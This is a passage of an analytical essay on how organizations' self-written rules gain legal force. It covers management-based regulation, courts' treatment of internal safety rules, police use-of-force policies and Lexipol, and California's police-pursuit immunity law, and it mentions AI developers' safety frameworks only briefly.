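# When compliance means following rules you wrote yourself

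## How an organization's own rules acquire legal force

A self-authored policy is a written rule that an organization sets for its own conduct and can normally amend on its own authority. For example, Wal-Mart instructed employees in its training materials and safety handbook to clean up a spill immediately, to cordon off the area until the floor was safe, and never to leave a spill unattended. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of the Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana, and sued the company for negligence. These rules became a large part of her case at trial.

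Many laws leave organizations to decide much of what their own rules say, then attach legal consequences to those rules. Such laws apply to police departments, employers, banks, factories and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The consequences differ from law to law, and an organization can write its rules with them in mind.

In an ordinary negligence suit like Wright's, a spill rule is at most evidence of what reasonable care requires. The jury may hear it, but judges the store by a standard that the store did not set. A legislature could give the same rule more legal force. It could offer *protection for having a policy*, which gives the store immunity or a defense once it adopts a spill rule that meets the statute's criteria, even if nobody put out a warning cone on the day of the fall. It could offer *protection for following a policy*, which gives the store a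 defense only if its employees did cordon off the puddle. Or it could impose *liability for breaking a policy*, which lets a regulator fine the store for the unguarded puddle whether or not anyone slipped. California chose this last design in 2025 for the largest AI developers, which face civil penalties for violating their own published safety frameworks, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A legislature can use any of these designs alone or with a legal floor, which is a minimum duty that applies whatever the organization's own policy says.

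### Regulating the plan

Governments more often write the rules themselves. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classified regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes a technique, such as a particular smokestack filter. A performance-based rule prescribes an outcome, such as a ceiling on emissions, and leaves the technique to the firm. Their third type, management-based regulation, leaves both to the firm but requires it to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Some laws also require the firm to carry out the plan.

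The system that the US Department of Agriculture adopted for meat and poultry plants in 1996 is a good example. A plant charts every stage of its processing, lists what could contaminate the food there, and picks the points where it can remove or reduce the danger. For each point it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do when a reading falls outside the limit. The department does not choose the limits or approve the plan in advance. It can read the plan and the records, and it can find a violation if the plan falls short of the general criteria or the plant ships contaminated food.

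Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for this approach where two conditions hold. First, firms differ so much from one another, or change so fast, that no single technique suits them all. Second, the outcome is hard or expensive for the government to measure; otherwise, the government could just set a target. Meat processing meets both conditions. Plants make products ranging from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza. Inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back.

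The main argument for letting firms write the rules is that managers know the weak points of their equipment and staff, and notice a change on the production line long before an inspector does. *Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), gives an example from the drug industry. An American company's head office sent about three inspectors to one of its Australian subsidiaries twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

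Braithwaite also thought that rules written for a single firm could change faster. An agency that waives a general rule for one company has to worry that competitors will ask for the same waiver. If a drug maker replaces an old quality test with a better process, an agency that deals with each firm's own rules can accept the change for that firm alone.

Braithwaite also expected self-written rules to be more precise than public ones. He gave the example of company accounts, which legislatures require to be "true and fair" because no detailed rule would suit both a bank and a manufacturer. Prosecutors then struggle to prove that a set of accounts is not true and fair. A company writing rules only for itself could be exact. But Braithwaite's model included an agency that would approve each firm's rules or send them back for revision, within minimum standards set by the legislature. Without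 that approval step, there is little in his argument to explain why a firm would be exact. Even with it, he conceded, company lawyers would slip provisions past the agency, and some firms would fail to write the required rules. He proposed heavier penalties for failing to write a rule than for breaking one. He said there was no satisfactory answer to the wider problem of evasion, but he suspected that complex public rules were no harder to evade.

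The other difficulty is checking whether firms plan sincerely and follow through. In *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, a Regulatory Review essay on the Paris climate agreement, Coglianese observed that the conditions that lead governments to this approach also make such checking hard. For example, Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and that in about half the visits the product line the inspector had come to see was not running. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, yet when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete hazard analysis. The 47 were under one percent of all plants, so the rate may not hold for the rest, but the review does show that a plant can have a defective plan even with an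 inspector on site every day.

Coglianese and Lazer built a small model to examine whether the law should make firms follow their plans or only write them. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's net payoff from carrying the plan out. The firm learns M only after it has planned. Without penalties, a firm plans if it expects M to exceed C, and then carries the plan out if M turns out positive. The government can add expected penalties P1 for not planning and P2 for planning but not carrying the plan out.

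Sometimes M would be positive, but firms don't search because they expect to gain too little from it. P1 is then enough, because a firm made to study the problem will act on its findings out of self-interest. Where M is negative, the firm will shelve the plan unless P2 is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is the worst one for the regulator, in which firms would neither plan nor follow through unprompted and the government must be able to enforce both.

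Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but not to carry it out. Coglianese argues in a Regulatory Review essay that the plans are not binding because enforcing them would punish firms for setting ambitious goals. He credits such laws with real reductions in pollution, though these fade. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, he and Jennifer Nash judged the gains from management-based approaches in general real enough to take seriously, but too small and unreliable to make the approach the mainstay of environmental protection.

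### Why "may" costs less than "will"

The worry about ambitious goals applies to single words as well. The following example is constructed, and its figures describe no real firm.

A firm is drafting a safety policy under a law that fines it for breaking its own published rules. It intends to test every product before release, but knows its deadlines create a 20% chance of missing a promised test. If it misses one, there is a 30% chance that a regulator will pursue the breach, and the fine is $1 million. Writing "we will test" therefore has an expected cost of 0.20 × 0.30 × $1,000,000, or $60,000, while "we may test" has no expected cost because skipping a test wouldn't break the rule. The drafter could prefer "may" without any bad motive, and the firm might intend to test just as often under either wording.

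Tougher enforcement does not help here. If the chance of pursuit doubles, the expected cost of writing "will" rises to $120,000, while writing "may" still costs nothing. The firm could instead take more care to avoid missing tests. Cutting the chance of a missed test from 20% to 5% would save $45,000 of the original $60,000, but the extra care costs money, while changing "will" to "may" saves the full $60,000 for free.

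Suppose instead that a statute requires the test whatever the policy says, with the same fine and the same chance of pursuit, and that the regulator fines each lapse only once. A missed test then costs the firm an expected $60,000 under either wording, so the looser verb saves nothing and the firm can save money only by missing fewer tests.

Customers can have a similar effect. If the binding promise "we will test" brings in $100,000 more profit than "we may test", making it leaves the firm $40,000 ahead. This works only if customers notice the difference between "will" and "may". If they reward any firm that has a safety policy, the firm can write "may" and earn the same $100,000 without taking on any risk.

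Suppose that just having a written testing policy gives a firm immunity from accident suits worth $500,000, and that there is no fine for breaching the policy. The firm gets the immunity whether it writes "we may test" or "we will test", so it has a strong reason to adopt a policy but no legal reason to care what the policy promises. If a legislature required the words "we will test", the firm would willingly write them, because it could ignore them without penalty. If the law instead protected only firms that *followed* their policies, the 20% chance of a missed test would carry an expected cost of $100,000 in lost immunity, and the firm would again have a reason to prefer "may".

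A firm can have an incentive to avoid planning before it writes any rules. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. The firm will plan if planning costs less than the expected gain of $100,000. They then add a 10% chance that planning reveals a change that helps only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to plan.

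In *Hospital Policies and the Standard of Care*, a defense lawyer writing for the law firm Jackson Kelly warns that a malpractice case is harder to defend when a hospital has titled its policies "standards of care", or has not made clear that they are guidelines to strive for, because plaintiffs' lawyers will argue that any departure from them is negligence. This is one lawyer's advice and does not show how many hospitals follow it. The softer wording is not necessarily evasive, since there can be a sound clinical reason to depart from a written procedure.

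### Internal rules in a negligence suit

The hospital lawyer worries about juries because most American courts do not automatically treat breaking one's own rule as negligence. Wright's case against Wal-Mart is a clear statement of the principle. The trial judge told the jurors that a violation of the store's rules was evidence of "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". Wal-Mart objected that a company can set itself standards higher than ordinary care. The jury found for Wright and put the damages at $600,000, reduced to $420,000 because it attributed 30% of the fault to her.

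In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because it found two mistakes in the jury instruction. First, Wal-Mart's rules did not necessarily express its view of ordinary care, since a store may want spills cleaned up quickly to look clean or to protect its merchandise. Second, even if the rules did express that view, it was irrelevant, because the test for negligence is what a reasonably careful person would have done. The court added that "this door swings both ways": a company's belief that it is being careful enough is no defense if it is not.

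Negligence law therefore already sets a minimum standard for the drafter in the constructed example. A store that wrote "employees may clean up spills" would still owe its customers reasonable care. The word "may" protects the store against a charge of breaking its own policy, but much less against a negligence claim from a customer who slips and breaks a hip.

The court called its rule "salutary" because it encourages companies to follow best practices without turning those practices into legal norms. The concern behind the rule dates back to at least 1898, when the Minnesota Supreme Court decided *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co.* A man crossing a street in St. Paul had stepped out behind one streetcar and into the path of another, and he sued the streetcar company. The Minnesota court held that the jury should never have seen the company's operating rules. It reasoned that if courts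 used such rules against the companies that wrote them, the most careful companies would be the worst off, and a company would find it in its interest "not to adopt any rules at all". Neither court pointed to a company that had dropped or weakened a rule for this reason. Both argued from incentives, as the constructed example does. The argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

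Courts also disagree about how much to protect organizations that set strict rules for themselves. Winters (1959), in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant’s Safety Rules in a Negligence Action*, listed leading decisions from Arizona, Kansas, Massachusetts and Ohio in favor of admitting company rules, and decisions from Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska against it. California courts admit an employer's rules and let the jury consider a violation, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *The admissibility of a defendant’s written policies and procedures*. New York courts exclude internal rules that demand more than ordinary care. USLAW's *internal policies the manage risk without raising standards of care* cites a moviegoer who tripped over a child in the aisle and tried to rely on the cinema's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes.

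A company's rule can be used against it in court even where the rule does not set the standard of care. Winters describes an Arizona case in which a railroad's rule required a crew member to go into an unguarded crossing before the crew allowed loose cars to roll across it. The court admitted the rule to show that the railroad knew, or should have known, that the practice was dangerous. The *Wright* decision in Indiana also left the manual itself admissible. A company that writes a strict rule can therefore still expect it to be used as evidence, which gives the company's lawyers some reason to prefer a softer one.

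### Three questions about any such law

An organization can make breaches of its policy hard to prove by using vague wording such as "may", "as appropriate" or "reasonable". Counting these words is a crude way to detect vagueness. A better test is whether an outsider could describe an event that would plainly violate the policy. Some looseness is legitimate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors cannot enforce a word like "appropriate" without being arbitrary, but also that very detailed requirements destroy the flexibility that justified the approach. Comparing texts is more informative than reading one alone. If an organization's wording softens soon after a breach becomes punishable, or if its internal instructions are exact while its public policy is loose, a need for flexibility does not easily explain the difference.

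Strategic loosening means weakening a policy, or the method behind it, to avoid its cost or the liability it creates. Organizations also loosen policies to correct mistakes, and they should drop a rule that requires a useless test. Dated versions of the policy show what changed and when. Judging the motive also requires knowing what the old rule was about to cost, what reasons the organization gave at the time, and whether the replacement protects people as well as the original did. A change made the week before a rule would have blocked a profitable product is suspicious, but the timing alone does not prove the motive. Keeping a rule that is costing the organization money is evidence against strategic loosening.

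Policies, training records and compliance offices do not show that the regime changes what people do, because an organization can have all of them and carry on as before, which scholars call symbolic compliance. The evidence has to concern conduct or its results and include some estimate of what would have happened without the law. After the meat and poultry rules took effect, the Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* roughly 10 to 60% less often, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not control for other changes in those years. A comparison with similar plants not covered by the rules would have been more informative, as would a comparison between places that adopted the same law at different times.

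## Police use-of-force policies

According to *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025), the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies largely write their own use-of-force policies, within limits set by state statutes and courts. No single federal law governs when American police officers may use force. A policy typically covers when an officer may shoot, what the officer should try first, and which incidents the officer must report. If an officer breaks the policy and someone gets hurt, the breach may have almost no effect on a federal civil rights suit, yet decide a negligence suit in state court.

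### The federal test

Federal suits over police violence usually rest on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. People bring them under Section 1983, a statute that allows suits against officials for violating constitutional rights. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an officer's force must be "objectively reasonable". Courts judge this from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, based on what the officer knew at the time. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, how much danger the officer and others faced, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. Under qualified immunity, an officer who fails this test can still avoid paying damages unless the law had already made clear that such conduct was unconstitutional.

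Department policy plays a small part in how federal courts judge an officer's use of force. In *Smith v. Freland*, a 1992 federal appeals case, a driver fleeing a traffic stop rammed a police car and drove around it, and an officer fired one shot and killed him. The department's policy prohibited shooting at moving vehicles. The court still ruled for the officer, because the question was whether he had violated the Constitution, not whether his department should discipline him. It reasoned that if department policy decided such cases, governments would have a motive to write the loosest policies they could. *Liability Implications of Departmental Policy Violations*, a 1997 article by Hall, a legal instructor at the FBI Academy, describes this as the typical approach of the federal courts.

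The reasoning is close to that of the Minnesota court that worried in 1898 about penalizing careful streetcar companies. Under Section 1983, a city can forbid its officers to shoot at cars without making itself easier to sue. A very permissive policy is riskier, because plaintiffs suing the city itself may argue, as Hall notes, that the officer followed the policy and that the policy caused the violation. The *Graham* standard therefore sets a legal minimum, and a department can adopt stricter rules with little added legal risk in federal court.

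Some judges admit a department's use-of-force policy as evidence of what a reasonable officer would do, while others exclude it, according to the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Do Use of Force Policies Matter in Excessive Force Cases*. The policy is unlikely to settle the case even when the jury sees it.

### New York's professional judgment rule

In negligence suits, by contrast, state courts often treat a police policy as evidence of the care that officers owed when no statute fixes the standard of conduct, Hall writes, much as jurors could hear about Wal-Mart's spill rules. New York gives the policy a larger role because of how it handles government immunity. Under its professional judgment rule, a city does not have to pay for injuries caused by an employee's judgment call, even a poor one. The courts reason that officials who feared a lawsuit over every decision would be reluctant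 to use their discretion. But the city must show that its employee actually exercised discretion, as a state court restated in *Devlin v City of New York* (2021).

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, tied this immunity to internal rules in *Haddock v. City of New York* (1990). In 1975, a city parks employee raped a nine-year-old girl in a playground maintenance shed. He had told the city he had no criminal record, but three months before the attack, the personnel department received a police report showing convictions for attempted rape and robbery. The department's own guidelines called for an individual assessment of employees with convictions, covering the seriousness of the crime, how long ago it happened and the nature of the job, but nobody assessed him.

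The court upheld a judgment of $2.5 million against the city. It held that a city's immunity "presupposes an exercise of discretion in compliance with its own procedures", and the city had neither followed its procedures nor made any decision about the man. The judges said they were not imposing a duty to remove him from the playground. If an official had weighed his record and left him there, the city might well have kept its immunity. *Haddock* is thus a judge-made form of protection for following a policy.

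The same court applied the rule to a police shooting in *Johnson v City of New York* (2010). In May 2005, officers chased an armed robbery suspect onto 126th Street in Manhattan, where he opened fire and five officers shot back. Tammy Johnson, who was outside with her 18-month-old daughter, lay down with the child behind a parked SUV, two vehicles from the van the suspect was using for cover. A bullet hit her elbow. She sued the city, arguing that the officers had broken the department's deadly-force guideline, under which officers "shall not discharge their weapons when doing so will unnecessarily endanger innocent persons".

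Johnson lost by four votes to three. The word "unnecessarily" was decisive for the majority because it left officers to judge when firing was necessary, even if bystanders were present. All the officers testified that they had a clear view of the suspect and saw no bystanders, and there was no evidence that Johnson was in the line of fire. The majority concluded that the officers had exercised the discretion the guideline gave them, so the city was immune and there would be no trial.

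The three dissenters thought a jury should hear the case. One officer had testified that he never looked for pedestrians before firing, and another that he had not looked until "after pretty much everything was done". In the dissenters' view, an officer who does not look for bystanders has not made a judgment about whether he is endangering them. This argument is much like the reasoning in *Haddock*, which the city lost because nobody had considered the risk at all. The majority answered that the officers had exercised judgment about an armed man who was shooting at them, and that failing to notice Johnson did not change that.

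The guideline did set some limits. The majority cited two earlier cases in which New York officers had violated police rules, one by firing at a suspect with a crowd in between and the other by firing at a man who was using a hostage as a shield. An outsider could describe a clear breach in such cases. But in the wide range of situations between those and an empty street, the wording favored the city. In *James v City of New York* (2020), a court cited *Johnson* when it found that the city had made an adequate initial case for dismissing another bystander's suit. Officers had opened fire on a man attacking them with a hatchet, and a stray bullet hit a woman running for cover.

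The department's rule had once been stricter. Fyfe (1978), in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion*, quotes its August 1972 order, which prohibited firing "where lives of innocent persons may be endangered". By 2005, the department had changed "may" to "will" and added "unnecessarily". Johnson would have had a stronger claim under the older text, because it is hard to argue that a gunfight two vehicles away did not put her and her daughter at risk.

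This looks like loosening, but the motive isn't clear from the two texts. A department could reasonably decide that an absolute rule was a mistake because it would stop officers from shooting at a gunman who was firing into a crowd. The department also still had a rule protecting bystanders 15 years after *Haddock*, even though the city could lose its immunity if officers broke it. If the department had only wanted to reduce liability, dropping the rule would have been safer.

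### Lexipol and the case against stricter wording

Many police departments buy their policies from Lexipol, a private company founded in 2003, instead of drafting their own. One of its founders, Bruce Praet, was a lawyer who defended police in lawsuits and had written a car-chase policy that earned his clients immunity under a California statute. *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2018) found that more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states used the company. Lexipol's staff said that 95% of California law enforcement agencies used it. Eagly and Schwartz requested manuals and correspondence from the state's 200 largest departments, and the responses were consistent with that figure.

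A subscribing department receives a draft manual that sorts policies into those required by law, those Lexipol considers best practice, and those that are discretionary. The department can adopt, change or reject any of them. Lexipol executives told Eagly and Schwartz that the company's lawyers, who focus on risk in the courtroom, often disagree during drafting with its content staff, who focus on risk to officers on the street.

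Lexipol advises departments against rules stricter than the law requires, and has used *Johnson* to explain why. In Lexipol's *Police Use of Force Policy* (2017), Mike Ranalli, a lawyer and former police chief who worked for the company, counted the judges who considered the case at its three stages. Seven sided with the city, and six thought there was enough evidence of a guideline violation to hold a trial. He suggested that slightly different facts could have put the case before a jury. A policy that follows the Fourth Amendment standard would give plaintiffs less to use against a department in state court while still satisfying the federal test.

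Ranalli also argued, on safety grounds, that a rule requiring officers to pay attention to everything in the background may be impossible to follow, because stress narrows their vision and hearing. He said an officer in a gunfight will not recall a list of prohibited acts, and he thought realistic training would do more good. He denied that he wanted officers to fire indiscriminately whenever they perceived a threat.

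The liability argument is sound but limited. *Haddock* makes a city's immunity depend partly on compliance with its own rules, so a city with fewer strict rules has fewer ways to lose it. But New York City won *Johnson* with a guideline that protected bystanders, which suggests that a department can keep such a rule and limit its liability by leaving room for judgment. Hall also suggests a disclaimer like the one the US Department of Justice attached to its deadly force policy in 1995, which denied any intention to create enforceable legal rights. He concedes that a disclaimer may not settle the matter in court.

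Copying the Fourth Amendment also leaves gaps. Stoughton (2020), in *How the Fourth Amendment Frustrates the Regulation of Police Violence*, points out that the Constitution regulates seizures, and that some police shootings are not seizures. Accidentally shooting a bystander is a likely example. A department that adopted only the constitutional standard might have no rule for someone in Johnson's position.

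Eagly and Schwartz mainly criticize Lexipol for treating policy as a way to reduce legal risk, whereas reformers since the 1960s have wanted policy to limit officers' discretion. They also object that the company does not disclose who writes its policies or how it chooses between competing interests, and that its copyright discourages departments from borrowing one another's rules. They credit it with giving small departments complete, current manuals that those departments could not have produced themselves, and do not conclude whether its policies are better or worse than departments' own. They recommend that Lexipol open up its drafting process, that local governments and courts take a more active part in policymaking, and that nonprofits and scholars write alternative model policies that work on Lexipol's platform.

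The company gave them thin answers about transparency. One vice president said he would love to put staff biographies on the website but had not yet had a chance. Another said departments could always call and ask. The company's best substantive defense is still Ranalli's article, which appeared before theirs.

The disagreement grew sharper after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. In *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (2022), Eagly and Schwartz report that Lexipol declined to add a de-escalation requirement or flat bans on chokeholds and shooting into cars. They also report that Lexipol opposed a California bill to allow force only when necessary and, after it became law, advised subscribers that nothing had changed and that they could keep relying on *Graham*. If Eagly and Schwartz are right that the law raised the standard, this was poor advice even for a department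 that cared only about liability, since its policy would now fall short of state law.

### What big-city policies leave out

Vague rules also come from sources other than Lexipol. *The Endogenous Fourth Amendment* (Obasogie and Newman, 2019) examines the force policies of the 75 largest American cities. Sutton and Dahir report that Obasogie and Newman coded each policy for 18 features. Every policy referred to the "reasonableness" standard from *Graham*, but only about half required de-escalation. About 31% required officers to exhaust alternatives before using force, and 17% required force to be proportionate. Obasogie and Newman concluded that most departments had repeated the Constitution's ambiguity and added qualifications that favored the police, when they could have turned the standard into specific instructions.

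*Constitutional Interpretation Without Judges* also reports that federal judges often cited, relied on or deferred to a police department's understanding of excessive force. This makes the process circular, because the Supreme Court sets a vague standard, departments copy it into their policies and add their own interpretation, and judges consult those policies to decide what the standard means.

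That can be reconciled with *Freland*, where the policy was irrelevant, if judges give a policy more weight when the officer complied with it than when the officer broke it. A department would then benefit in federal court from writing a permissive policy but would not be hurt by writing a strict one. Obasogie and Newman's findings suggest such an imbalance, but measuring it would require comparing similar cases with and without a breach.

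Policies have become stricter since then. Sutton and Dahir collected the rules of the 100 largest cities through 2023 and compared them with data on 89 of those cities from 2015 and 2016. The share of departments prohibiting chokeholds rose from 22% to 92%, and the share requiring officers to intervene against a colleague's excessive force rose from 29% to 95%. In the newer data, 48% had some version of a rule that force must be necessary, which is a stricter standard than *Graham*. Still, only 54% treated deadly force as a last resort, and 41% restricted using pepper spray on people in handcuffs.

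Protests and new legislation also put departments under pressure to tighten their rules, so liability alone does not explain this change. At least 31 states passed laws on the use of force after 2020. The duty to intervene, the most widely adopted reform, is a poor measure of how much discretion remains, because an officer can have that duty and still work under a general standard as loose as before.

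Many of the new rules have exceptions, too. *Can 8 Wait?* (McCreary, Craig and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the policies of 65 Florida agencies against eight reforms promoted by the advocacy group Campaign Zero. Almost a third of the agencies had adopted all eight, but most of the requirements applied only "when feasible" or had similar conditions. For example, an exception to the rule that officers must give a warning before shooting is legitimate because there is sometimes no time to give one, but it also makes a breach hard to prove. The paper recommended that police trainers make clear how rare such exceptions should be.

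### Do stricter rules reduce shootings?

The New York City Police Department's 1972 order is the classic test. State law allowed officers to shoot in defense of life or to arrest people for certain violent felonies. The order required them to try every other reasonable means first, and it banned warning shots and most shooting at moving vehicles. It also created a board, chaired by the department's highest-ranking officer, to review every firearm discharge.

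Fyfe, who worked at the city's police academy, analyzed 3,827 reports that officers filed after firing their guns between 1971 and 1975. The number of officers firing in an average week fell from 18.4 before the order to 12.9 after it, a drop of about 30%. The number of people the police killed fell from 1.6 to 1.0 a week. Arrests for violent felonies rose by about 30% over the five years, so a decline in police activity does not easily explain the change. Officer deaths and injuries in these incidents also fell, so the change did not seem to make officers less safe.

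More than half of the drop came from warning shots. If officers who fired only warning shots are excluded, the average calculated from Fyfe's totals fell 15%, from 14.6 officers a week to 12.4. Officers may also have reported some warning shots as accidents. Fyfe noticed a surge in accidental shots into the air by officers who said they had "tripped on curbs" while chasing suspects. The review board usually sent officers to retraining for an accident but recommended discipline for a warning shot.

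The order seems to have had the most effect on shots that officers could choose not to take. Again leaving out warning shots, the number of officers who fired to stop a crime or an escape fell from 2.0 a week to about 0.5, while the number who fired in defense of life fell proportionally much less, from 10.6 to 8.7. This fits part of Ranalli's argument, since a written rule probably affects an officer under fire less than one deciding whether to shoot at a fleeing burglar, but its effect on the second officer is a good reason to have it.

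Fyfe was cautious about attributing the decline in shootings to the order. He had only 19 months of usable data from before it. Shootings had been rising steeply and peaked in May and June 1972, just before the order took effect, so some decline might have come anyway. The Black Liberation Army, a radical group, had also carried out most of its attacks on officers in the earlier period. According to a fact sheet from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the department credits its long-term decline in officers shot largely to a 1969 procedure for documenting shootings and learning from them, and partly to the 1972 rules.

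Comparisons between departments also suggest that policy affects officers' use of force. Fyfe's *Police Shooting* (1988) reported that differences in surroundings did not explain why shooting rates varied among ten large jurisdictions, and that department philosophy and policy appeared to matter. Terrill and Paoline's *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017) examined 3,340 incidents of non-deadly force at three agencies and found that officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily. With only three agencies, though, it is hard to separate the effect of policy from other differences between departments, such as training, supervisors and recruits. An earlier federal study by Terrill and co-authors found no single policy approach that was best on every outcome, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *William Terrill*.

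*Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) had a much larger sample. Jennings and Rubado used 5,141 fatal police shootings from 2000 to 2015 to estimate death rates for more than 1,100 departments. The only policy they found that predicted lower rates was a requirement that officers file a report whenever they point a gun at someone without firing. About 46% of agencies had such a rule in 2013. In an essay for Good Authority, Jennings and Rubado estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted it. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

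The rule is appealing because it is cheap and leaves little room for argument about whether an officer complied. But Jennings and Rubado say they have not shown that it causes fewer deaths, and their interviews suggested that the departments most committed to good practice might be the ones that adopt it. They also took the policies from a 2013 survey and the deaths from a 16-year period, so some deaths happened before the rule existed. The police department in Norwich, Connecticut, for example, introduced its rule around 2009.

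*US law enforcement policy predictors of race-specific police fatalities during 2015–16* (Thomas, Reeves and colleagues, 2021) gives a good reason to be wary of this kind of study. It used the same 2013 survey to compare 449 agencies, all of which had been involved in at least one killing. It did not test force rules, but among the policies it did test, having a mission statement predicted a 30% lower rate of killings. Only 15 of the agencies lacked one, and it is hard to believe that writing a mission statement saves so many lives. More likely, the agencies without one differed in other ways.

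Chovatia (2025) used a better design, which compares changes in cities that adopted a reform with changes over the same period in cities that did not. Across 94 large cities, having chokehold bans, de-escalation policies and comprehensive reporting rules together was associated with fewer police shootings. The results for killings were more mixed. This method removes fixed differences between cities, but a city that adopts three reforms may also get a new chief or new training at about the same time, which could also affect shootings. In Florida, McCreary and colleagues linked fewer force reports to policies on de-escalation, exhausting alternatives, and using a scale that matches force to resistance. Only de-escalation was also among the three policies in Chovatia's study. McCreary and colleagues warned that their sample was small.

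I would not put much weight on any one estimate, but strict rules probably reduce some shootings, especially where a department enforces them.

### Strict rules without lawsuits

None of these studies tests what happens when a broken rule exposes a city to a lawsuit. New York's police department enforced its 1972 order itself. By August 1976, its review board had ruled on 2,155 shootings, recommending retraining in 395 cases, discipline in 167 and criminal charges in 26. *Haddock* came 18 years after the order, so it cannot have contributed to the decline that Fyfe measured. His results support a strict rule with internal enforcement, but they don't show whether civil liability would have added anything.

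Liability might lead a city to train and supervise its officers more closely so that they follow the rule, or to take Lexipol's advice and write a weaker one. A useful study would compare New York departments with similar ones in states where breaking department policy does not threaten immunity, and track both the wording of their policies and the shootings by their officers before and after 1990.

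## Immunity for police agencies that adopt a car-chase policy

New York City won *Johnson* because the judges thought its officers had stayed within the department's guideline. Under section 17004.7 of California's Vehicle Code, by contrast, a police agency with a suitable written policy on car chases owes no damages when a fleeing driver crashes into someone, whether or not its officers followed the policy. The agency must now also train its officers on the policy, but its immunity still depends almost entirely on having one.

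California agencies are normally liable when their employees drive negligently. Officers are personally immune during a chase, so a bystander who blames the police has to sue the agency. According to Sherman's *Will California's pursuit immunity protect public safety or set dangerous precedents?* (2025), the legislature adopted section 17004.7 in 1987 to reduce crashes. It offered agencies immunity as a reward for writing safety rules.

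### The chase at the high school

The best-known criticism of the section came from a court that applied it, the California Court of Appeal, in *Nguyen v. City of Westminster* (2002). Westminster police tried to stop a stolen van, and the driver fled into a high school parking lot just as classes ended. An officer followed the van across the lot and an athletic field and rammed it twice. The van kept going toward a gate where students had gathered, hit a pool of water, and knocked a dumpster into Khuong Van Nguyen, seriously injuring him. He and his wife sued the city, and he died before the case was over.

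At the time, a policy had to cover only four subjects: supervision, the number of police cars, coordination with other jurisdictions, and guidelines for when to start or end a chase. Under the last requirement, courts had denied immunity to the cities of Gardena and Perris because their policies left the decision to each officer's discretion. Westminster's policy listed eleven factors for officers to consider, including the seriousness of the offense, pedestrian traffic and the weather. It also called for "sound discretion and judgment", but the court held that the list was specific enough.

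A police training consultant testified for the family that chasing the van through the school grounds was reckless. The court replied that under earlier decisions it was "irrelevant" whether the officer had followed the policy, or whether the department had put it into practice at all. The judges ruled for the city "reluctantly". They wrote that nobody would ever know whether Westminster's officers had followed their policy, because the city did not have to prove it. They complained that the law gave a "get out of liability free card" to any agency that went through the formality of adopting a policy, and they urged the legislature to reconsider the law.

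California's design does have an advantage over New York's rule, because agencies can adopt strict policies with less legal risk. Lexipol warns departments that plaintiffs can use such policies against them, but a California agency could ban chases over traffic offenses and keep its immunity even if an officer broke the ban and the fleeing driver hit someone. A strict rule might still hurt the agency in other suits, such as one over a patrol car that hits a pedestrian. For most chase crashes, though, the law gives an agency no reason to avoid strict rules or to enforce them.

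### What the 2005 amendment added

The legislature responded with Senate Bill 719, which the governor signed in October 2005. The California Highway Patrol's *Report to the Legislature Senate Bill 719 Police Pursuits* (2024) includes the text. In the bill's findings, the legislature cited 46 deaths from California police chases in 2003, including 12 bystanders, and declared its intent to decrease the number of chases.

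Since July 2007, a policy has had to meet twelve minimum standards, which FindLaw reproduces. It must address:

- when to start a chase
- how many police vehicles may take part
- communications
- the supervisor's role
- driving tactics
- ramming, roadblocks and other ways to stop a car
- how to decide on a safe speed
- air support
- when to end a chase
- how to arrest the suspect afterward
- chases that cross into another jurisdiction
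- reporting and review

The agency must train officers on these subjects every year and require all of them to certify in writing that they have received, read and understood the policy. Adopting such a policy is still voluntary.

These standards mostly prescribe which topics a policy must cover. A policy must define when officers may start a chase and address the balance between catching a suspect and protecting the public, but the statute does not specify which offenses justify the danger. A department that chases speeding drivers and one that chases only violent felons could both qualify.

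The amendment also did not make immunity depend on what officers do in a chase. In the California Court of Appeal's *Riley v. Alameda County Sheriff's Office* (2019), a car fleeing sheriff's deputies in Oakland ran a red light and hit William Riley's motorcycle. Before the crash, the deputies had received orders to end the chase, and Riley argued that they had kept going. The court said this dispute was irrelevant to the appeal.

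Mitchell (2005) reported in *Romero bill on police pursuits signed* that Candy Priano, a campaigner for changes in chase policies, called the bill virtually meaningless. She was right that it left agencies free to chase as often as before. But it helped people like Nguyen by letting people injured in police chases claim from the state's fund for crime victims.

### How many officers have to sign

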